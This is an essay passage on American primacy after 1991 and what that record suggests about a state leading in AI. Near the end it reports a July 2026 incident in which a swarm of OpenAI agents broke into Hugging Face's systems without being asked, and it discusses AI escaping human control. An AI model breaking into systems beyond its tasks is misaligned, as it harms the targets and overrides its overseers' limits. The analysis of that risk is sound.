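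The political losses have no agreed measure. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who said using force in Iraq was the right decision fell from about seven in ten in March 2003 to fewer than four in ten by early 2008. Trust in government also fell over those years, but it had been unusually high after September 11, and the financial crisis then reduced it further, so the war's share of the decline is uncertain.

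The evidence that the Iraq war damaged American and British credibility is better. In August 2013 the British government asked Parliament to approve the principle of military action against Assad for using chemical weapons. The prime minister, David Cameron, admitted that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost by thirteen votes even though the intelligence was much stronger than it had been on Iraq. President Obama then turned to Congress for approval, found too little support, and accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons.

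The wars also took up senior officials' time. In November 2011, Obama told the Australian parliament that after a decade of two costly wars, the United States was turning its attention to Asia and the Pacific. He spoke ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization and nearly a year after American commanders judged that China had an early version of a missile for attacking aircraft carriers.

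### What primacy paid for

Brooks and colleagues make the best-known case that the benefits of America's global role outweighed its costs. They call the strategy "deep engagement", which means keeping alliances and troops in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East and leading international institutions. They avoid the word primacy because they regard America's superior strength as a fact and the strategy as a choice about how to use it.

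Brooks and colleagues argue that American protection discourages attacks on allies and gives those allies less reason to arm themselves in ways that frighten their neighbours. Washington can also use its protection to restrain its allies. South Korea began working towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s, when it feared that the Americans might leave, and stopped under American pressure. During George W. Bush's presidency, Washington opposed steps by Taiwan towards formal independence while continuing to deter China. Brooks and colleagues think that if the United States withdrew, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia might all build nuclear weapons, and accidents and crises would become more likely.

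Some of the economic benefits come from bargaining power. American officials told Ikenberry that South Korea had accepted unfavourable changes to a 2012 trade agreement because it did not want to damage the alliance. Brooks and colleagues also credit American military power with keeping sea lanes open and helping the dollar remain the world's main reserve currency, which lets Americans borrow more easily.

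They say much less about how large these benefits are. They cite an estimate that the Korean agreement would add $10 billion to $25 billion to American output over ten years, less than the Iraq and Syria wars cost in four months. The dollar's status is worth far more, but it also depends on the size of the American economy and the depth of its financial markets, and nobody knows how much the alliances contribute to that status.

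Most of the value therefore has to come from preventing wars between great powers. Benjamin Friedman and Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours fewer commitments, estimated in 2011 that ending all American alliances and bringing the troops home would save $900 billion over ten years. That is $90 billion a year, or a little over half of 1 per cent of American output at the time. If a great-power war would cost the United States a full year's output, keeping the alliances would pay for itself by lowering the chance of such a war by slightly more than half a percentage point a year. The alliances could easily have an effect that small, but no historical record is long enough to detect it. Nuclear weapons might have kept the peace even without the alliances.

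Advocates of restraint answer that the alliances could just as easily draw the United States into a war. The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* replies to Brooks and colleagues that alliances are likely to fail where conflict is most likely and are unnecessary in most other places. In this view, they mainly lead Washington to take on burdens that it should leave to others. Eugene Gholz debated Brooks and Wohlforth at the Cato Institute in 2017. He and Daryl Press had earlier argued that distant wars do little economic harm to a neutral country because trade shifts to other routes. They made an exception for the Strait of Hormuz, the one sea lane that both sides of this debate agreed was vital. American military power failed to keep it open in 2026, when Iran closed it after the United States and Israel attacked.

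The historical evidence on entrapment favours Brooks and colleagues. They cite research showing that most alliance treaties contain escape clauses and that clear cases of a small ally dragging a great power into war are very hard to find; neither Iraq nor Afghanistan was such a case.

The more serious danger is the temptation to use force, and Brooks and colleagues concede that a country with forces all over the world has more opportunities to do so. But they argue that the case for this danger "essentially boils down to one case: Iraq", which accounted for 67 per cent of American casualties and 64 per cent of the budget costs in all the wars since 1990. They also expected the United States to learn from Iraq, as it had from Vietnam, after which it avoided large ground wars for years. International Security's *Why America Should Not Retrench*, a policy brief based on the article, says the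 strategy can continue on much less money than the United States spent after 2001.

Their numbers are out of date, because the casualties run only to 2010 and the costs to 2011. According to Costs of War, Afghanistan had cost more than $2 trillion by 2019, compared with $1.79 trillion for Iraq and Syria through 2023, though the two counts may differ in some details. Two very expensive wars in twenty years look less like an aberration than one would. Still, alliances with Japan or Germany did not require the United States to invade Iraq, and both sides in the debate could favour keeping most of the benefits while giving up wars of that kind.

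### Whether unipolarity is over

Brooks and Wohlforth assessed the American lead again in "The Myth of Multipolarity" (2023). A multipolar world needs at least three states of roughly equal strength at the top, and a bipolar one needs two. They thought China was the only plausible challenger and still fell well short. They divided the equipment a state needs to project power around the world into thirteen categories, such as nuclear submarines, satellites and heavy transport aircraft. China had more than a third of the American capability in only two of them. American companies earned more than half of the world's high-technology profits, while Chinese companies earned about 6 per cent.

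They accepted that the American lead had shrunk and said the world had moved from total to "partial" unipolarity. China could now make it very dangerous for American forces to operate near its coast, but not in other regions, and building a global military like America's would take decades.

The political scientist Øystein Tunsjø had already argued in *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics* (2018) that the world can be bipolar even if the two leading states are unequal, as long as both are far ahead of the third. He compared China with the Soviet Union around 1950, whose economy was only about a third the size of America's when scholars began to call the world bipolar. China's economy is much closer to America's today, and no other country is close to China. The comparison is weaker on military power, because the Soviet army could threaten to overrun Western Europe, the most valuable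 region outside America, while China would have to cross water to conquer Japan or Taiwan.

Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper replied to Brooks and Wohlforth in 2023 that the world is already multipolar, though unevenly so, because states such as India can increasingly act independently. Such independence is better evidence about hegemony than about polarity, since a state can ignore Washington without being its equal. Turkey did so in 2003, when almost everyone agreed that the United States had no rival.

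Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The output figures below use the International Monetary Fund's April 2025 forecasts for that year. The measure from the political scientist Michael Beckley multiplies output by output per person. He reasons that a country with many poor people has to use much of its output to feed and govern them.

| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
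|---|---|
| Manufacturing output, 2023 | about 160% |
| Output at purchasing power parity | 133% |
| Output at market exchange rates | 63% |
| Beckley's measure at purchasing power parity | 43% |
| Military spending at market exchange rates | 36% |
| Beckley's measure at market exchange rates | 10% |

China's factories and shipyards would matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan that lasted for years. The American fleet and bases matter more for bombing a country on another continent, and China's total output hardly counts there. The United States still has the global military lead that unipolarity requires, but by most measures it no longer has the economic lead, and its military advantage in the waters around China is doubtful. "Partial unipolarity" is a fair description, although it may stretch the meaning of "unipolarity".

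The US government has condemned its own earlier ambitions. The second Trump administration's National Security Strategy, issued in December 2025, said that after the Cold War, foreign policy elites had convinced themselves that "permanent American domination of the entire world" was good for the country. The strategy called this goal undesirable and impossible. It accused those elites of misjudging how long Americans would carry global burdens, letting allies leave their defence to the United States, and ruining the country's industrial base through free trade.

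This is close to what advocates of restraint had been saying for thirty years, but the same document kept much of the goal of primacy. It called for the United States to have the world's most powerful military and to stop other countries from dominating the world or, in some cases, their regions, much as the Pentagon's planners had in 1992. It also said that the Middle East would no longer dominate American foreign policy, but the United States began bombing Iran less than three months later. A strategy paper that blames previous governments is weak evidence of what caused American decline, and this one was not a good guide to what the administration would do.

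### Overreach and the growth of others

The American share of world output was 22 to 26 per cent in 1990 and about 27 per cent in 2025, so the United States did not decline by that measure. China's share rose from less than 2 per cent to about 17 at market exchange rates. America's rich allies had the largest relative losses, with Japan's share falling from about 14 per cent to less than 4.

China's rise began with the economic reforms of 1978, long before the United States invaded Iraq. A simple calculation suggests that the cost of the wars made little difference to the relative size of the two economies. If the United States had invested the entire $1.79 trillion from Iraq and Syria in projects that returned 8 per cent a year, a generous assumption, American output would now be about 0.5 per cent larger, and China's economy would be 62.7 per cent the size of America's instead of 63 per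 cent. If it had invested the full $8 trillion, more than a quarter of which was still to be spent in 2021, the figure would still be almost 62 per cent.

The fall in America's share of world military spending, from 47 per cent in 2003 to 33 per cent in 2025, also has little to do with exhaustion. The 2003 figure was high partly because the country was fighting two wars. Since then China has grown richer while spending a fairly steady share of its income on arms, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has raised military budgets across Europe. American free-trade policy may have sped up China's growth, as the 2025 strategy argues, but that was a commercial choice, and many of its supporters opposed the invasion of Iraq.

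Overreach may have mattered more by delaying America's response to China's rise. George W. Bush called China a "strategic competitor" during his 2000 campaign, and in April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft. After September 11 his administration wanted Beijing's cooperation against terrorism. In November 2002 Jiang Zemin told the Communist Party that China had a twenty-year "period of strategic opportunity" to develop. An administration without wars in Iraq and Afghanistan might have restricted technology exports earlier, or bought more long-range missiles and submarines instead of armoured trucks to protect troops from roadside bombs. It could have made it harder for China to challenge the United States militarily, but it would not have stopped China's growth without cutting off trade, which few in Washington wanted at the time.

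The wars probably did more damage to American and allied support for the use of force than to American resources. Memories of Iraq helped keep Obama from striking Syria in 2013, and they may explain why Trump sent no army to occupy Iran in 2026, but they did not prevent him from going to war.

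## What the episode suggests about a state that leads in AI

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to produce a new unipolar moment. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company, predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that building it would require millions of specialised chips. If China could get the chips, he wrote, China and the United States would both have such systems and the world would be bipolar. If American export controls kept the chips out of China, only the United States and its allies would have the systems, and the world would be unipolar for at least a while.

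Like Krauthammer in 1990, Amodei inferred results from capability. He thought the United States and its allies might then take "a commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage". In a footnote, he described a more limited aim of keeping authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance while everyone shared the scientific and medical benefits. The American wars after 1991 are evidence of what a government can do with superior capability, though not of how powerful AI will become.

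### Whether a lead in AI would last

Amodei thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can eventually help make better ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete domination over all rivals. The United States never had such an advantage after 1991, since Russia could still destroy the country. Its military lead also did not reinforce itself in the way Amodei describes, because owning an aircraft carrier does little to help a country design the next one.

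A lead in AI could grow because the follower falls further behind. It could also matter more because progress speeds up while the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose a rival is always seven months behind and capability, on some imagined scale, doubles every *d* months. The leader is then 2^(7/*d*) times as capable, and this ratio rises as *d* gets shorter.

| Months for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
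|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 3.4 times |
| 1 | 128 times |

Nobody has such a scale, and a system 128 times as capable by one measure might be only a little better at winning wars. Still, the calculation shows why people who expect AI to improve itself quickly care about a lead of a few months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. But a rival can catch up by stealing or imitating a model, which is much easier than copying a carrier fleet.

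### The argument from the Gulf War

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, uses the Gulf War to illustrate what better technology can do in war. By his account, Iraq had at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the coalition and plenty of time to dig in, yet it lost the ground war in a hundred hours. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, so his example does not show that a lead of a few years is decisive. His argument about AI also depends on a prediction that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would quickly produce decades of progress in military technology.

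A seven-month lead in AI would become a 25-year lead in weapons only if military technology advanced about 43 times as fast as usual during those months. Research might conceivably speed up that much, but a military also has to build weapons, test them and learn to use them. The F-35 fighter took about fourteen years to get from its main contract to its first combat-ready squadron. A leader in AI would probably benefit first in cyberattacks and other software, which need no new factories.

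If Biddle is right that the coalition's technology kept losses so low only because the Iraqis also blundered, a similar victory over China would depend on Chinese incompetence. A much larger technological gap than the one in 1991 could make an opponent's skill irrelevant. But the Gulf War left Saddam Hussein in power, so even on Aschenbrenner's reading it shows only how quickly a state with better technology can destroy an army in open desert.

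Critics of this reasoning point to Afghanistan, where the United States had better technology of every kind and the Taliban still returned to power. Governments fight most wars with a fraction of their strength because they do not care enough about the outcome to use more. A leader in AI would have the same problem unless AI let it win with so little effort that commitment hardly mattered, which is roughly what advocates of an American lead expect.

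### How far ahead the United States is

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies controlled roughly 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House figure of 74 per cent for the United States. The seven-to-one lead in Kahl's figures is close to the American lead of about nine to one in military spending over second-placed Japan in 2003.

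The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Kumari, drawing on reporting by Fortune in September 2026, describes American companies as still months ahead. Data from the measurement platform Larridin suggested that some recent Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracked at around a fifth of the cost, while American models kept their advantage on the most complex ones. Judging the American lead by computing power alone would therefore overstate it.

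Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in the most advanced models and services while China spreads slightly weaker but cheaper ones around the world and builds AI into factories and machines. He thought this more likely after President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let the American company Nvidia sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. His forecast depends on progress staying gradual enough for China's strength in manufacturing to matter. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, a lead in models might matter more than everything else on his list.

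The official American aim is more ambitious. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the president's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Yet the administration also approved the chip sales. In September 2026, around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit, it announced a hotline with the Chinese government for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline.

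Dominance is a poor aim by the test for overreach because it is hard to check whether a government has achieved it or what it was supposed to require. Trump said that September that "whoever wins AI wins", but he did not say what the winner would do with the victory.

### Easy successes and cheap wars

American leaders misjudged Iraq partly because their forces had just won several quick wars against weak armies. This danger would remain with AI and might well grow. A government with better AI would probably use it first where it worked best, perhaps to disable a weak state's air defences or read its leaders' messages. Officials could learn little from those successes about governing the country, just as they learned little about Baghdad from the fall of Kabul.

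AI could also make wars seem to require less sacrifice. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by the political scientists Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, suggests that machines could replace enough soldiers and intelligence officers for the United States to cut its defence budget without losing combat power. Lonergan and Jensen cite this in support of restraint, a strategy of fewer military commitments and more investment at home. But a president who could send machines where George W. Bush had to send about 160,000 people would have one less reason to stay out of a war. If Pfundstein Chamberlain is right that opponents discount threats that require little sacrifice, the machines would also make American threats less convincing, and the president might have to use the machines more often.

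Better forecasting could reduce the danger, since an AI system might estimate the cost of an occupation more accurately than Mitch Daniels did and simulate many versions of the aftermath. But officials in 2003 already had good warnings of the disorder and ignored or rejected them. Someone who wants a particular answer can also limit what a simulation can show, as the controllers of Millennium Challenge did.

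### Demands on a nuclear-armed rival

A very strong state has trouble persuading weaker states that its demands will stop, which helps explain why they sometimes refuse those demands. AI would probably make this problem worse. A government that gives in to an ordinary superpower can hope that the balance of power will change in a few decades, but it has no such hope if it lets a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. Refusal would stop being a problem for the leader only if its lead were so large that it no longer needed anyone's agreement.

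China also has far more means to resist than Iraq had, including nuclear weapons and an economy that is larger than the American one by some measures. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that a country in this position would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate it through AI. It could begin with spying and hacking and might eventually bomb data centers. They thought the fear of such attacks could deter every government from making the attempt. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Beijing might also act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to building AI as capable as people.

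The calculation is the one that Debs and Monteiro used for Iraq, except that here the country that is behind considers attacking. Let *q* be the chance, in Beijing's estimation, that the United States is about to gain lasting dominance, *L* the loss this would mean for China, *C* the cost of sabotage, including retaliation, and *s* the chance that sabotage works. Attacking looks worthwhile when

*q* > *C* / (*s* × *L*).

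If sabotage would certainly prevent American dominance and would do China a tenth as much harm as that dominance, it makes sense whenever the chance of dominance is above 10 per cent. If sabotage would work only half the time, the threshold is 20 per cent. If it would probably start a nuclear war, it could harm China as much as American dominance would, and no amount of suspicion would justify it. Nuclear weapons therefore make open attacks less likely, though they do less to prevent hacking that a government can deny.

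Outsiders can find a data centre in satellite pictures, but they cannot see how capable the model inside it is. China could therefore overestimate a rival's capability, as the United States did in Iraq, and sabotage a project that was far from achieving dominance.

In his recent proposals, Amodei tries to combine competition with agreement. He wants outside evaluators to work inside the AI companies, companies in democratic countries to coordinate on the pace of progress, and the American government to seek an agreement with China. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

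Amodei also writes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If the American lead is about seven months, the United States could not take that much time under his own condition unless it widened the lead or China slowed down as well. Kumari reports that Amodei expects tighter chip controls and better security against theft to widen the lead over the next three to five years.

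Tighter controls would make Chinese agreement harder to get. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The newspaper would probably have criticised most American plans. But China, like earlier targets of American demands, has reason to doubt a country that asks for its cooperation while trying to stay ahead of it.

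According to Kumari, Amodei thinks an agreement needs strong verification, or should be narrow enough that cheating would not give one side an overwhelming military advantage. Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed supports his view. Inspectors would find it even harder to prove that no copy of a piece of software exists.

### Machines in place of soldiers and informants

AI could help most with the problems the United States had in controlling Iraq. By Quinlivan's guideline, the occupation needed more soldiers than the United States could keep there, partly because soldiers must spend time at home between tours. Machines need maintenance but not home leave, so if they could patrol streets and guard buildings as well as soldiers do, a state might be able to field enough of them. No army yet has machines that could do this work in a hostile city.

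AI might also replace some informants by searching camera footage, phone records and payments for signs of insurgent activity. As an invented example, suppose a system flags 90 per cent of insurgents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The table shows the result of using it on 100,000 men.

| Insurgents among the men | Insurgents flagged | Innocent men flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
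|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

Where insurgents are common, this system would be more accurate than tips that are right half the time, and no neighbour would have to risk his life to inform on them. But where they are rare, eleven of every twelve men flagged would be innocent, so arresting them all could produce more enemies than it removed. Insurgents would also adapt, as the Iraqi bomb-makers did when the Americans jammed their radio signals.

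The nearest real example of control through automated surveillance is Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where most of the country's Uyghurs live. In 2019 Human Rights Watch described a police system there that gathered personal data and flagged people for investigation. The region has seen no open revolt since, but the Chinese government also hired huge numbers of police and detained perhaps a million people. The government already controlled the territory and was willing to rule without the population's goodwill.

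Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023 is a less encouraging example for a state with superior technology. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used AI to list tens of thousands of suspected militants, though the army denied that the system identified targets. Hamas was still an organised force when a ceasefire began two years later.

AI might therefore let a ruthless enough occupier keep order with little local help, which would weaken one of the main reasons the United States failed in Iraq. But the Americans wanted to leave behind a stable and friendly government, and surveillance cannot make people support one. An occupier could instead give up that aim, settle for obedience, and keep its machines in place indefinitely.

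Weaker parties will have AI too. Kumari cites Fortune's figure that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of last year's downloads from Hugging Face, a website that offers models anyone can run and adapt. A guerrilla group with a cheap drone that steers itself to a target would no longer have to worry about radio jamming. In Posen's terms, the contested zone could become more dangerous even if the United States commanded the sea and the upper air more thoroughly than before. Better sensors might have found more of Iran's mines and missile launchers near the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, but shipowners would still have had to believe that hardly any were left before sending ships through.

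### Paying or suppressing the excluded

The defeated parties in Afghanistan and Iraq had little to lose by fighting the new order. AI could weaken this motive for revolt by making the leading state rich enough to buy its opponents' consent. The United States managed something similar in Iraq when it paid Sunni fighters $300 a month. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI and then offer its benefits to other countries in return for their support.

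The leader could instead use AI to make revolt not worth attempting. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example, surveillance and armed machines cut the chance of a successful revolt from 30 to 10 per cent. The expected winnings would then be 10, less than the 15 a party loses by revolting, so even a party that got nothing from the new order would have no reason to fight. Such repression might be much more stable than the occupation of Iraq, as long as the machines kept working and stayed under the leader's control. It would also remove a practical reason for treating the losers decently.

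A state that leads in AI would have difficulty winning other powerful states' consent by sharing the technology's benefits, because it could later withdraw them. It could reassure those states by accepting binding rules, as Ikenberry recommended, but a government that expects its lead to be permanent has less reason to do so, because it does not expect to need the rules' protection later. Kumari worries that countries other than the United States and China may have little say in the rules for AI. AI would therefore probably preserve the danger of exclusion between states, and hopes of a lasting lead could increase it.

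### Suppliers and companies

AI gives other governments more power to push back, at least for now, because the leading state depends on so many of them. According to CSIS, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan are home to firms that the United States cannot easily replace in making advanced chips. China controls 98 per cent of the supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90 per cent of all rare earth minerals. During a trade dispute it announced export controls on critical minerals, though it later withdrew them. In 2003 Turkey could close one route into Iraq, but the Netherlands could do much more harm to an American AI programme because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

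Lonergan and Jensen conclude that the United States should invest at home, look for economic partners and rely less on trade restrictions. They warn that the Trump administration's growing number of military operations risks overextension. Their argument assumes that China's progress in AI does not threaten American survival, because nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. This assumption is their main disagreement with Amodei and Aschenbrenner, and they offer little proof of it. A sufficiently advanced AI system might find missile submarines or block the other side's launch orders. Nobody has shown that AI could do this reliably, and attempting it would be extremely risky against a country that needs only a few surviving warheads to destroy several cities.

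The American government also does not own the most capable AI systems, as it did its army, so a president can't use a national lead in AI as readily as a lead in aircraft carriers. Lonergan and Jensen report that in 2025 Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion, sums far larger than most countries' national security budgets. The companies want foreign customers, workers and materials, so they may resist a government that tries to keep the technology at home. They may also encourage the government to compete with China, because fear of China helps them argue for lighter regulation and more government support.

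AI systems may not do what their owners want. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's computers, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei cites this incident as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and says similar but less severe ones have happened at other companies, including his own. Bauschard objects that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control but treats it as an obedient tool of governments when he writes about China.

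The objection has some force, although Amodei also says that Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control. The wars after 1991 are little help in understanding this risk because American forces followed orders, even though leaders overestimated what those forces could achieve in Iraq. Leaders who relied on AI could also overestimate its power, and they could wrongly believe they controlled it.

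### What one historical case can support

The unipolar period shows that a huge lead in capability does not guarantee political results. But it cannot establish how often such leads fail, especially since people tend to cite it because its largest wars went badly. Other cases of technological superiority give different impressions.

At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost about fifty men. The battle is a better example than the Gulf War of technology overwhelming an opponent, and Britain then dominated the government of Sudan until 1956. But Britain was willing to rule by force and through local leaders, and it did not try to build a democracy.

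From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it could not keep the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe, blockading West Berlin or building its own bomb. For much of that time it had only a few dozen bombs, and few Americans wanted another world war. The comparison suggests that a country can lead in a revolutionary technology for several years and still have too little of it, or too little will, to dominate anyone. This period may be a better guide than the unipolar moment to a short AI lead over China, because the Soviet Union, like China, was a great power rather than an isolated minor one. However, the comparison fails if a lead in AI compounds because AI systems help design their successors, which atomic bombs could not do.

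In all these cases, the leader's aims mattered as well as the size of its lead. Amodei's aim of preventing Chinese military dominance requires much less of other states than remaking their governments would, and it resembles the limited aim the United States achieved in Kuwait. Export controls can advance this aim without China's consent, at least while suppliers cooperate. But keeping a rival behind is also a form of primacy, and Beijing has little reason to believe that Washington would stop there.

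The American record gives more reason to doubt plans in which the leader uses AI to decide how other countries are governed. Anyone proposing such a plan needs to explain which parts require other people's cooperation and what the leader would do if they refused. A large enough advantage might make that cooperation unnecessary, but nothing the United States achieved after 1991 shows how large it would have to be.
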